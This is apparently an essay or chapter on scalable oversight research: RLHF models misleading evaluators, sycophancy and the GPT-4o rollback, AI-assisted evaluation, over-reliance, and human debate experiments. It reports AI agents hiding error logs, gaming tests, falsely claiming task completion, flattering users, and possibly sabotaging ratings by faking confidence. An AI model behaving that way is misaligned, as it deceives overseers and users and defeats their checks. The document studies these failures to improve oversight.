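An early example comes from OpenAI's 2017 research with DeepMind on learning from human comparisons of short video clips. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Extra evaluators watching from the same angle would probably have made the same mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

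Lang and colleagues analysed the general problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that evaluators see only part of what an AI system does, fill in the rest from their own beliefs, and judge the result by its estimated value. For any way of behaving, averaged over many attempts,

estimated value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training on these judgments finds the behaviour with the highest estimated value. If that behaviour doesn't also have the highest true value, evaluators must overestimate it more than the truly best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", and a reduction in underestimation that lowers true value "overjustification".

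In a hypothetical software installation task, an evaluator values a working installation at 10 points but sees only the agent's log. Agent A succeeds 70% of the time and reports every failure, so its true and estimated values are both 7. Agent B succeeds half the time and hides its error messages. The evaluator believes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success and values B at 9, although its true value is 5. Training on these judgments would favour B.

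In one example of overjustification, an agent always succeeds but leaves such a short log that the evaluator values its work at only 6. Another agent also always succeeds, but spends 2 points' worth of time and money on a detailed report, so its true and estimated values are both 8. Training therefore favours the second agent, which wastes effort on looking good.

An evaluator who learned about B's habit would stop trusting clean logs, so the example depends on evaluators not updating their beliefs as the agent's behavior changes. Lang and colleagues also show that researchers can sometimes recover the true values if they know what evaluators saw and how evaluators interpreted it. In other cases, different sets of values would lead to exactly the same judgments. Researchers then need to show evaluators more, as OpenAI did with the white lines, or get the missing information some other way.

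### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in language models. They compared models before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each of two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long text from QuALITY and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators came from Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the text and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
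- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a coding benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY texts, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they based the reward on evaluators' habits. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing those two tests correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

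The table shows the results before and after RLHF. False acceptance is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
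| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' work, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540).

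Before RLHF, a wrong argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, wrong arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests and the original model's program did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original's.

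A failed replication casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the texts, and that the model being trained was given only the first few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model usually had too little text to work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it (its d, in the terms of the earlier example, was close to zero), so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

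Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full texts. They also switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

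They tested only the general reward on the reading task and didn't repeat the study with people. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were cut off, but they don't expect this to explain most of that experiment's result.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that cuts like these are common in popular training software. They say they withheld the text from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document, and they cite earlier debate experiments with the same restriction. Chandna and colleagues respond that judges in those experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

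The replication shows that the original figures are poor estimates of the effect of well-designed RLHF, but the evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment still shows what can happen when a reward depends on persuasiveness and can't reflect whether an answer is true. The same may happen to a team whose evaluators can't check the work. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this, because models trained on correctness improved and misled people far less often.

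The before-and-after test is worth copying, because approval can rise when answers become more convincing without becoming better. Evaluators should judge wrong answers from the model before and after training, without knowing which version wrote them. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise in the false acceptance rate from 40% to 60% takes about 94 independent judgments of wrong answers from each version.

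### Rewarding agreement

Evaluators may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which they define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. When the user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy dropped by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user claimed to be unsure.

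To see whether evaluators had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how each feature affected evaluators' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

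Training can turn a small preference like this into a large difference in behaviour. If evaluators choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.24. But with β = 0.1, fully optimised training would make that answer 11 times as common relative to an equally good answer that doesn't agree with the user.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher if the correction also explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the answer that agreed with the user higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less often when the misconception was harder.

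The test was deliberately hard, since each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers had no personal stake in the misconception, which probably made it easier for them to choose the correction.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained increasingly adjusted its feedback to please the user and repeated the user's mistakes. But when the researchers chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. When they added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, the chosen answers were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen without it.

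Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so evaluators' comparisons can't be the only cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so to some extent. When the user also named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included fine-tuning on example answers as well as preferences, so researchers who want to remove sycophancy should check the examples too.

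It's also uncertain how well these tests match what people mean by sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that researchers measure it in five ways but don't evaluate how people perceive the responses. Changing a correct answer is clearly a fault, but people may disagree about whether a warm reply is flattery or politeness.

### The GPT-4o update

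On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (quoted by lennxa), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

One cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

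Unlike hired evaluators, the people who give these ratings are also the ones being flattered. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic yes and a month later regret quitting, but only the first reaction affects the rating.

OpenAI says that before the release, its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to approve the release tracked it, and testers weren't explicitly asked to look for it.

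A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured whether users liked the model, and the new training signal had rewarded the same thing. An independent check has to measure something else, such as whether the model still corrects a user who is wrong. The testers' unease was statistically weaker evidence, since it was vague and came from a few people, but it didn't depend on the same ratings. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

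Researchers can give such impressions more weight by deciding in advance how they will respond if testers raise a concern. For example, they could delay a release until someone has turned the concern into a specific test and run it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI announced other fixes, including changes to its training methods and to the instructions it gives the model.

### Mistakes in research by AI agents

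Users could recognise the GPT-4o problem once they had the model, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of AISI, considers mistakes that might go unnoticed. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to study whether the next one is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

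Some of this work requires judgments that are hard to check, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. If agents learn from reviewers' approval, training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, as in the invented example above. Human researchers also want approval, but the paper argues that training optimises agents for it more strongly.

The paper gives more reasons agents' mistakes may be hard to find. Agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and revealing its purpose to the model being tested. They can also produce more research than reviewers have time to read, or use arguments that people can't follow. Because agents share training data and often the same weights, they may repeat one another's mistakes.

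Shared mistakes can make reviewers far too confident that a model is safe, even if they read every study. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a new model isn't scheming, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the overall chance of scheming is about 5%.

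The paper cites evidence that 2026 models cut corners. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many mistakes of this kind are still relatively easy to catch, so these figures are not evidence that agents' mistakes already get past careful reviewers.

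In an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about part of this work. He argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though he thinks some other kinds may be especially hard to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has often corrected its mistakes, but they attribute this to repeated testing rather than to good judgment at the first attempt. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea.

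Carlsmith's optimism is most convincing where researchers can safely repeat an experiment or test its predictions on weaker models. It is less convincing for the final judgment about whether those results apply to a more capable model, because a mistake there could go undetected until deployment.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments to test their argument but don't run them. In one, a red team has an AI agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with help from other agents. Since the red team knows where the mistakes are, the researchers could measure how many of each kind the blue team misses. However, mistakes that an agent hides on request may differ from those that training produces. Wen and colleagues found such a difference with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified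 flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than chance on their RLHF-trained model.

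## Giving evaluators help from an AI

An evaluator who would miss a mistake alone may catch it with help from an AI system. But the AI can be wrong too, and an evaluator who trusts it too much will repeat its mistakes. Researchers have tried several designs. In the paracetamol example from earlier, where a confident answer said that any cold remedy was safe to add, they would work like this:

- **Criticism.** The AI points out that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, and the evaluator decides whether the criticism is correct.
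- **Fact-checking with sources.** The AI searches the web and shows quotations, such as the ingredients of a common cold remedy. It may also give its own verdict.
- **Arguments for both answers.** The AI writes one case that any cold remedy is safe and another that some aren't, and the evaluator compares them.
- **Routing by confidence.** The AI rates the answer first. If it is confident, its rating stands, and if not, a person rates the answer.

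In rater assistance, the AI provides criticism, fact-checking or two-sided arguments, and a person gives the verdict. Routing, which researchers at Google DeepMind call hybridization, divides the items between people and the AI.

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that evaluators who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of involving a person.

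### Criticism of summaries and code

OpenAI ran two early tests of criticism written by AI, both with models that are now old. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of long passages. Labelers who got help also saw up to eight criticisms from a model, any of which they could adopt with a click and reword.

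With help, labelers found about 50% more faults. The increase might have come only from labelers accepting false criticisms, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. These writers then checked whether labelers had found the flaw and whether the labelers' other criticisms were valid.

| Summaries with a deliberate flaw | Without help | With help |
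|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of false criticisms hardly changed, but as the total grew, the number of false ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, labelers missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time.

Help also made labelers stricter about the model's own summaries. They found fault with 78% of these instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, in which case they give an evaluator little help. Larger models didn't clearly close this gap.

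Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

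For comparison, contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per item, yet they found far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Many also didn't know the Python libraries used in the code, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

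Contractors preferred AI criticisms to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. Most of CriticGPT's training had used planted bugs, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary work. However, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, and most of that data wasn't code.

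CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial matters. Longer criticisms caught more real problems but contained more false alarms. To control this, the researchers generated several criticisms of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer criticisms, so a team that can tolerate false alarms can set it higher.

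In another test, contractors started with CriticGPT's criticisms and edited them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors without help and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. But contractors with this help caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

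### Fact-checking with sources

Checking a criticism can be as hard as checking the original answer, unless the AI also shows its sources. Google DeepMind tested this in *Human AI complementarity*, published in October 2025. Evaluators from Prolific judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot produced in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the researchers used the majority label as ground truth.

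The AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict among the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict. If 30 outputs remained and 24 of them called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 80%.

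The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual evaluators were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several evaluators was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the evaluators' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for these sentences therefore gained about 30 correct verdicts (280 × 0.108) and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

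The researchers then tested nine ways of showing evaluators the AI's work, and included a group that got no help. Each group had about 72 people. The table gives the average accuracy of individuals in five of these groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What evaluators saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
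| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Reports arguing for both verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row. Evaluators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better than the unaided group when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. This happened even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken.

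Adding a confidence score to the full report didn't prevent over-reliance. Showing only the overall verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while the verdict alone had no clear effect. Offering evaluators a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the full report either.

Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The quotations were probably still useful in many cases where the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The reports for both verdicts neither helped nor misled people much. They were twice as long as any other form of help, which may have been too long for people to read, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

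When evaluators with quotations handled the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when evaluators without help handled them. The quotations may not explain the whole difference, because the evaluators who used them could have taken part in earlier experiments, while the unaided judgments came from the first round. In a later round, unaided individuals were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations made no detectable difference in that round, and the full report with verdicts and a confidence score made evaluators less accurate. Routing low-confidence sentences to evaluators still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

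Researchers therefore need to retest the AI's help as evaluators gain experience. They should also choose the confidence threshold using different items from the ones they measure accuracy on. Google DeepMind's team chose 62% because it was among the best thresholds for the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the accuracy they report for routing may be slightly too high.

### Two experiments on trusting an AI's answer

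Two biases can lead to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. An evaluator might first believe an AI's answer because it comes from an AI, and then notice mainly the evidence that supports it.

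Recchia and colleagues studied these biases in two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted, and then answered again. Their instructions included techniques that participants in the first sandwiching test had found useful, such as testing each option separately. The researchers had already asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly, and it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

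Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the model's 75% because they rejected more of the model's correct answers than they corrected wrong ones. In the extended version by Recchia and colleagues, each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly. To reach 71% overall, participants must have rejected about 103 of the model's 576 correct answers.

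Some of the 72 successes had little to do with oversight. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together useful information from its replies. The remaining 12 included people who seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

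Before the conversation, half the participants read arguments that a language model had written for both answers. These participants moved less toward the model's answer than the others did, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Overall, the arguments made no clear difference to accuracy.

The arguments also made participants' probabilities less accurate. The average Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Participants who hadn't seen the arguments usually deferred to the model with high confidence, which improved their scores because the model was right three times out of four. The result could easily be different with a less accurate model.

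The researchers also offered some participants a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating how they asked questions. The offer made no significant difference, and nobody earned the bonus. Because it didn't directly reward correct answers, this is a weak test of whether paying for accuracy helps.

The second experiment gave people much more time and let them use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers from Upwork answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 per question. They stated a probability for each answer before seeing anything from GPT-4. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and gave a new probability, knowing only that the model was usually right. Finally, they did about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools and gave a last probability. Half of them also received six questions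 from GPT-4 that were meant to guide their research.

Participants were right 74% of the time without the guiding questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant couldn't settle a legal question and leaned toward GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct."

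The guiding questions weren't very good. For the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the guiding questions were slightly less accurate than those without (72% vs. 74%). There was no clear difference in the second wave of 39 people, who had revised instructions and could earn $15 for each correct answer. They also became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

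Another ten people did the research without seeing anything from an AI. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answers may have pulled both strong and weak participants toward the model's accuracy. However, the group without AI help was very small, and the experimenters hadn't assigned people to it at random.

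The rise in confidence is consistent with confirmation bias but doesn't prove it. Someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer might also find web pages that seemed to support the wrong side of a hard legal question. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to track confidence in the same wrong answers among people who didn't know what the AI had said. Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

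### How to test for over-reliance

In a 2024 talk, Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explained how help can raise evaluators' average accuracy while making them worse on the items where the AI is wrong. To find out whether this is happening, researchers can follow four steps:

1. Have evaluators judge each item before they see any advice.
2. Show them the AI's advice, with some errors planted in it, and ask how far they agree.
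3. Let them revise their judgment.
4. Calculate accuracy separately for items with right and wrong advice, and compare it with accuracy before the advice.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this approach to test an AI that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. Some of the AI's scores were deliberately false. The researchers didn't tell the evaluators this, but did tell them that the AI could be wrong.

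The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They later excluded eight of these changes, for example because an expert couldn't have verified the error from the video alone. That left nine scores that were too high and 17 that were too low.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were right or nearly right. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also noticed excessive praise more often than excessive criticism (51% compared with 40%).

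The experts could disagree with the AI's advice without changing their scores, because they already had scores of their own. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing good advice. An experiment that recorded only revisions would have missed most of the errors the experts noticed.

On the unaltered items, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. This isn't good evidence that the AI helped, because no group scored the videos twice without it, and a second look alone might have reduced the error. The researcher who set the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used various averages of the experts' first scores as the correct scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

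Asking evaluators for a first answer can affect how they use advice, so researchers could include another group that sees the advice immediately, as most evaluators would in practice. They should also avoid planting too many errors, since evaluators who notice several false scores may become unusually suspicious. In the teaching-video study, more than a quarter of the scores were false.

### What people add when the AI is more accurate

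These experiments give some support to the view that people add little once an AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share e of two-option items. People who see its answers correct a share c of its errors and wrongly reject a share f of its correct answers. They improve on the AI only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f, or equivalently e > f / (c + f)

In the experiment with GPT-3.5, participants corrected 38% of the model's errors and rejected about 18% of its correct answers. At those rates, they could have improved on the model only if it had been wrong more than 32% of the time, but it was wrong 25% of the time.

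The teachers were better at telling good advice from bad, disagreeing with 44% of the bad advice and 10% of the good. If evaluators on a two-option task disagreed with the AI at the same rates and always overruled it when they did, they would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. With an AI that is wrong on five of 100 items, they would correct about two errors and introduce nine or ten. Accuracy would fall from 95% to about 88%, so asking people to approve every answer can make the results worse.

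Google DeepMind's researchers reply that people and AI systems make different mistakes. The low-confidence sentences support this, since the AI was wrong on 39.5% of them and people did better. The AI can also catch mistakes that people miss. In the teaching-video study, it detected that a video on meiosis placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of the cell cycle. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The researchers found 16 cases in which the AI may have caught something that the experts as a group had overlooked, but they call this an upper limit because some may be ordinary disagreements.

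A serious weakness of routing by confidence is that people never see the items where the AI is confident and wrong. The fact-checker was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were among the sentences where the AI was confident, so better evaluators or better help couldn't have corrected them. They made up about three-quarters of the mistakes that remained in the best combination.

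The other reply is that someone has to check the AI, even if people are less accurate on average. The researchers needed people's labels to learn that the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. *Human AI complementarity* also warns that advanced AI raters might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Such an AI could report high confidence in a false verdict, and a system that routes by confidence would then not send that verdict to people to check.

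Even if an AI could accurately predict what people value, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues would keep some human involvement, because values change and because an AI that recognises a test might behave differently once it is in use.

I think both replies are sound, but neither requires people to rate everything.

It makes more sense to send people the items where the AI is unsure, along with a random sample of the rest. In the fact-checking study, a random sample of 200 confident verdicts would have contained about 15 errors. Trained fact-checkers should examine this sample without seeing the AI's verdicts, which could influence them.

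This check works only while experts can still recognise the correct answer. Google DeepMind's researchers expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, and say there may already be no good way to get them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

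## Having people judge debates

The first human debate experiments involved no AI. Language models in 2019 couldn't argue well enough to be worth judging, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed that people play every part, with two arguing for opposing answers and a third judging. Researchers could then test, without waiting for AI debaters, whether people are good enough judges.

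*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method these experiments were meant to test. Two AI systems take turns making short statements up to a limit, a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The judge needs to check only a small part of the argument. Suppose an answer depends on two claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for ten levels. The full argument ends in 1,024 basic claims, but if the debaters narrow their disagreement to one claim at each level, the judge only has to decide the last one.

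In Irving and Askell's example of choosing a holiday, one debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater is skilled and has nothing better to say, the judge can take this as evidence that no other objection would have succeeded.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify whatever ability the judge has. A good judge could follow arguments that the judge would never have thought of, while a biased judge might reward debaters for exploiting the bias. Debate might therefore work with judges above some threshold of ability and make things worse with judges below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and they didn't know whether most people were above the threshold.

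The experiment was meant to test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Debaters need to train against each other, because honest debaters who beat beginners might do worse against practised liars. Even after this training, there may be a better dishonest strategy that nobody has found.

Irving and Askell had already tried some informal debates. In one game, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew, plus a single pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People find it hard to lie quickly and fluently, though an AI system might not. Irving and Askell call such giveaways "tells" and suggest showing judges a finished transcript to remove some of them.

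Transcripts caused a different problem when experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge who was present misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, one judge could ask questions throughout, and a second set of judges then read the transcript.

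### How dishonest debaters won

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes more serious trials that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The honest debater defended the right answer, and the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one.

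At first the debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to Mechanical Turk workers. The team worried that these workers would rush, so it switched to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or asking new ones to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion first. They could propose a misleading way to break down the problem and then make only true statements within it.

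The team responded with a stricter format in which both debaters state their answers and supporting claims at the same time, then object to each other's claims. The next round concerns one disputed claim, and the judge decides the debate based on the narrow question left at the end.

This made ambiguity more useful to liars. In the team's practice example, the dishonest debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The liar can plausibly say that "between" includes 5 if the honest debater challenges the second claim, or that it excludes 5 if the honest debater challenges the addition. That ambiguity is easy to clear up, but in the physics debates "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, and debaters had little room in 250 characters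 to define every such phrase.

The team addressed this with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate, and quote the answer to the judge. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the honest debater challenges the claim that there are two primes in that range. If the copy says 5 is included, the honest debater points out that the liar has counted 5 twice. If the liar gives different answers at different times, the judge can see the inconsistency.

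Researchers can copy an AI system for cross-examination, but they can't copy a person. Barnes and colleagues suggest two substitutes. In the first, when an answer comes as a surprise, the debaters return to an earlier round, commit to a definition and replay the debate from there. In the second, which they hadn't tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the same question from the debater's notes. AISI lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination with human debaters as an open problem.

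Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater knows where the mistake is. In one debate about water squirting from pipes, the dishonest debater used an argument based on Bernoulli's principle. The honest debater was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The team's rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so the dishonest debater could at least force a draw.

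If an argument has 64 steps and one is false, a debater who knows which one can reach it in six rounds by choosing the half that contains it each time. A debater who has to guess has a one in 64 chance of ending at the false step. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step and has no reason to doubt the argument. Researchers call arguments whose flaws are this hard to locate obfuscated arguments. According to AISI, recent theoretical work identifies conditions under which a new format, prover-estimator debate, avoids them, but nobody has tested it with people.

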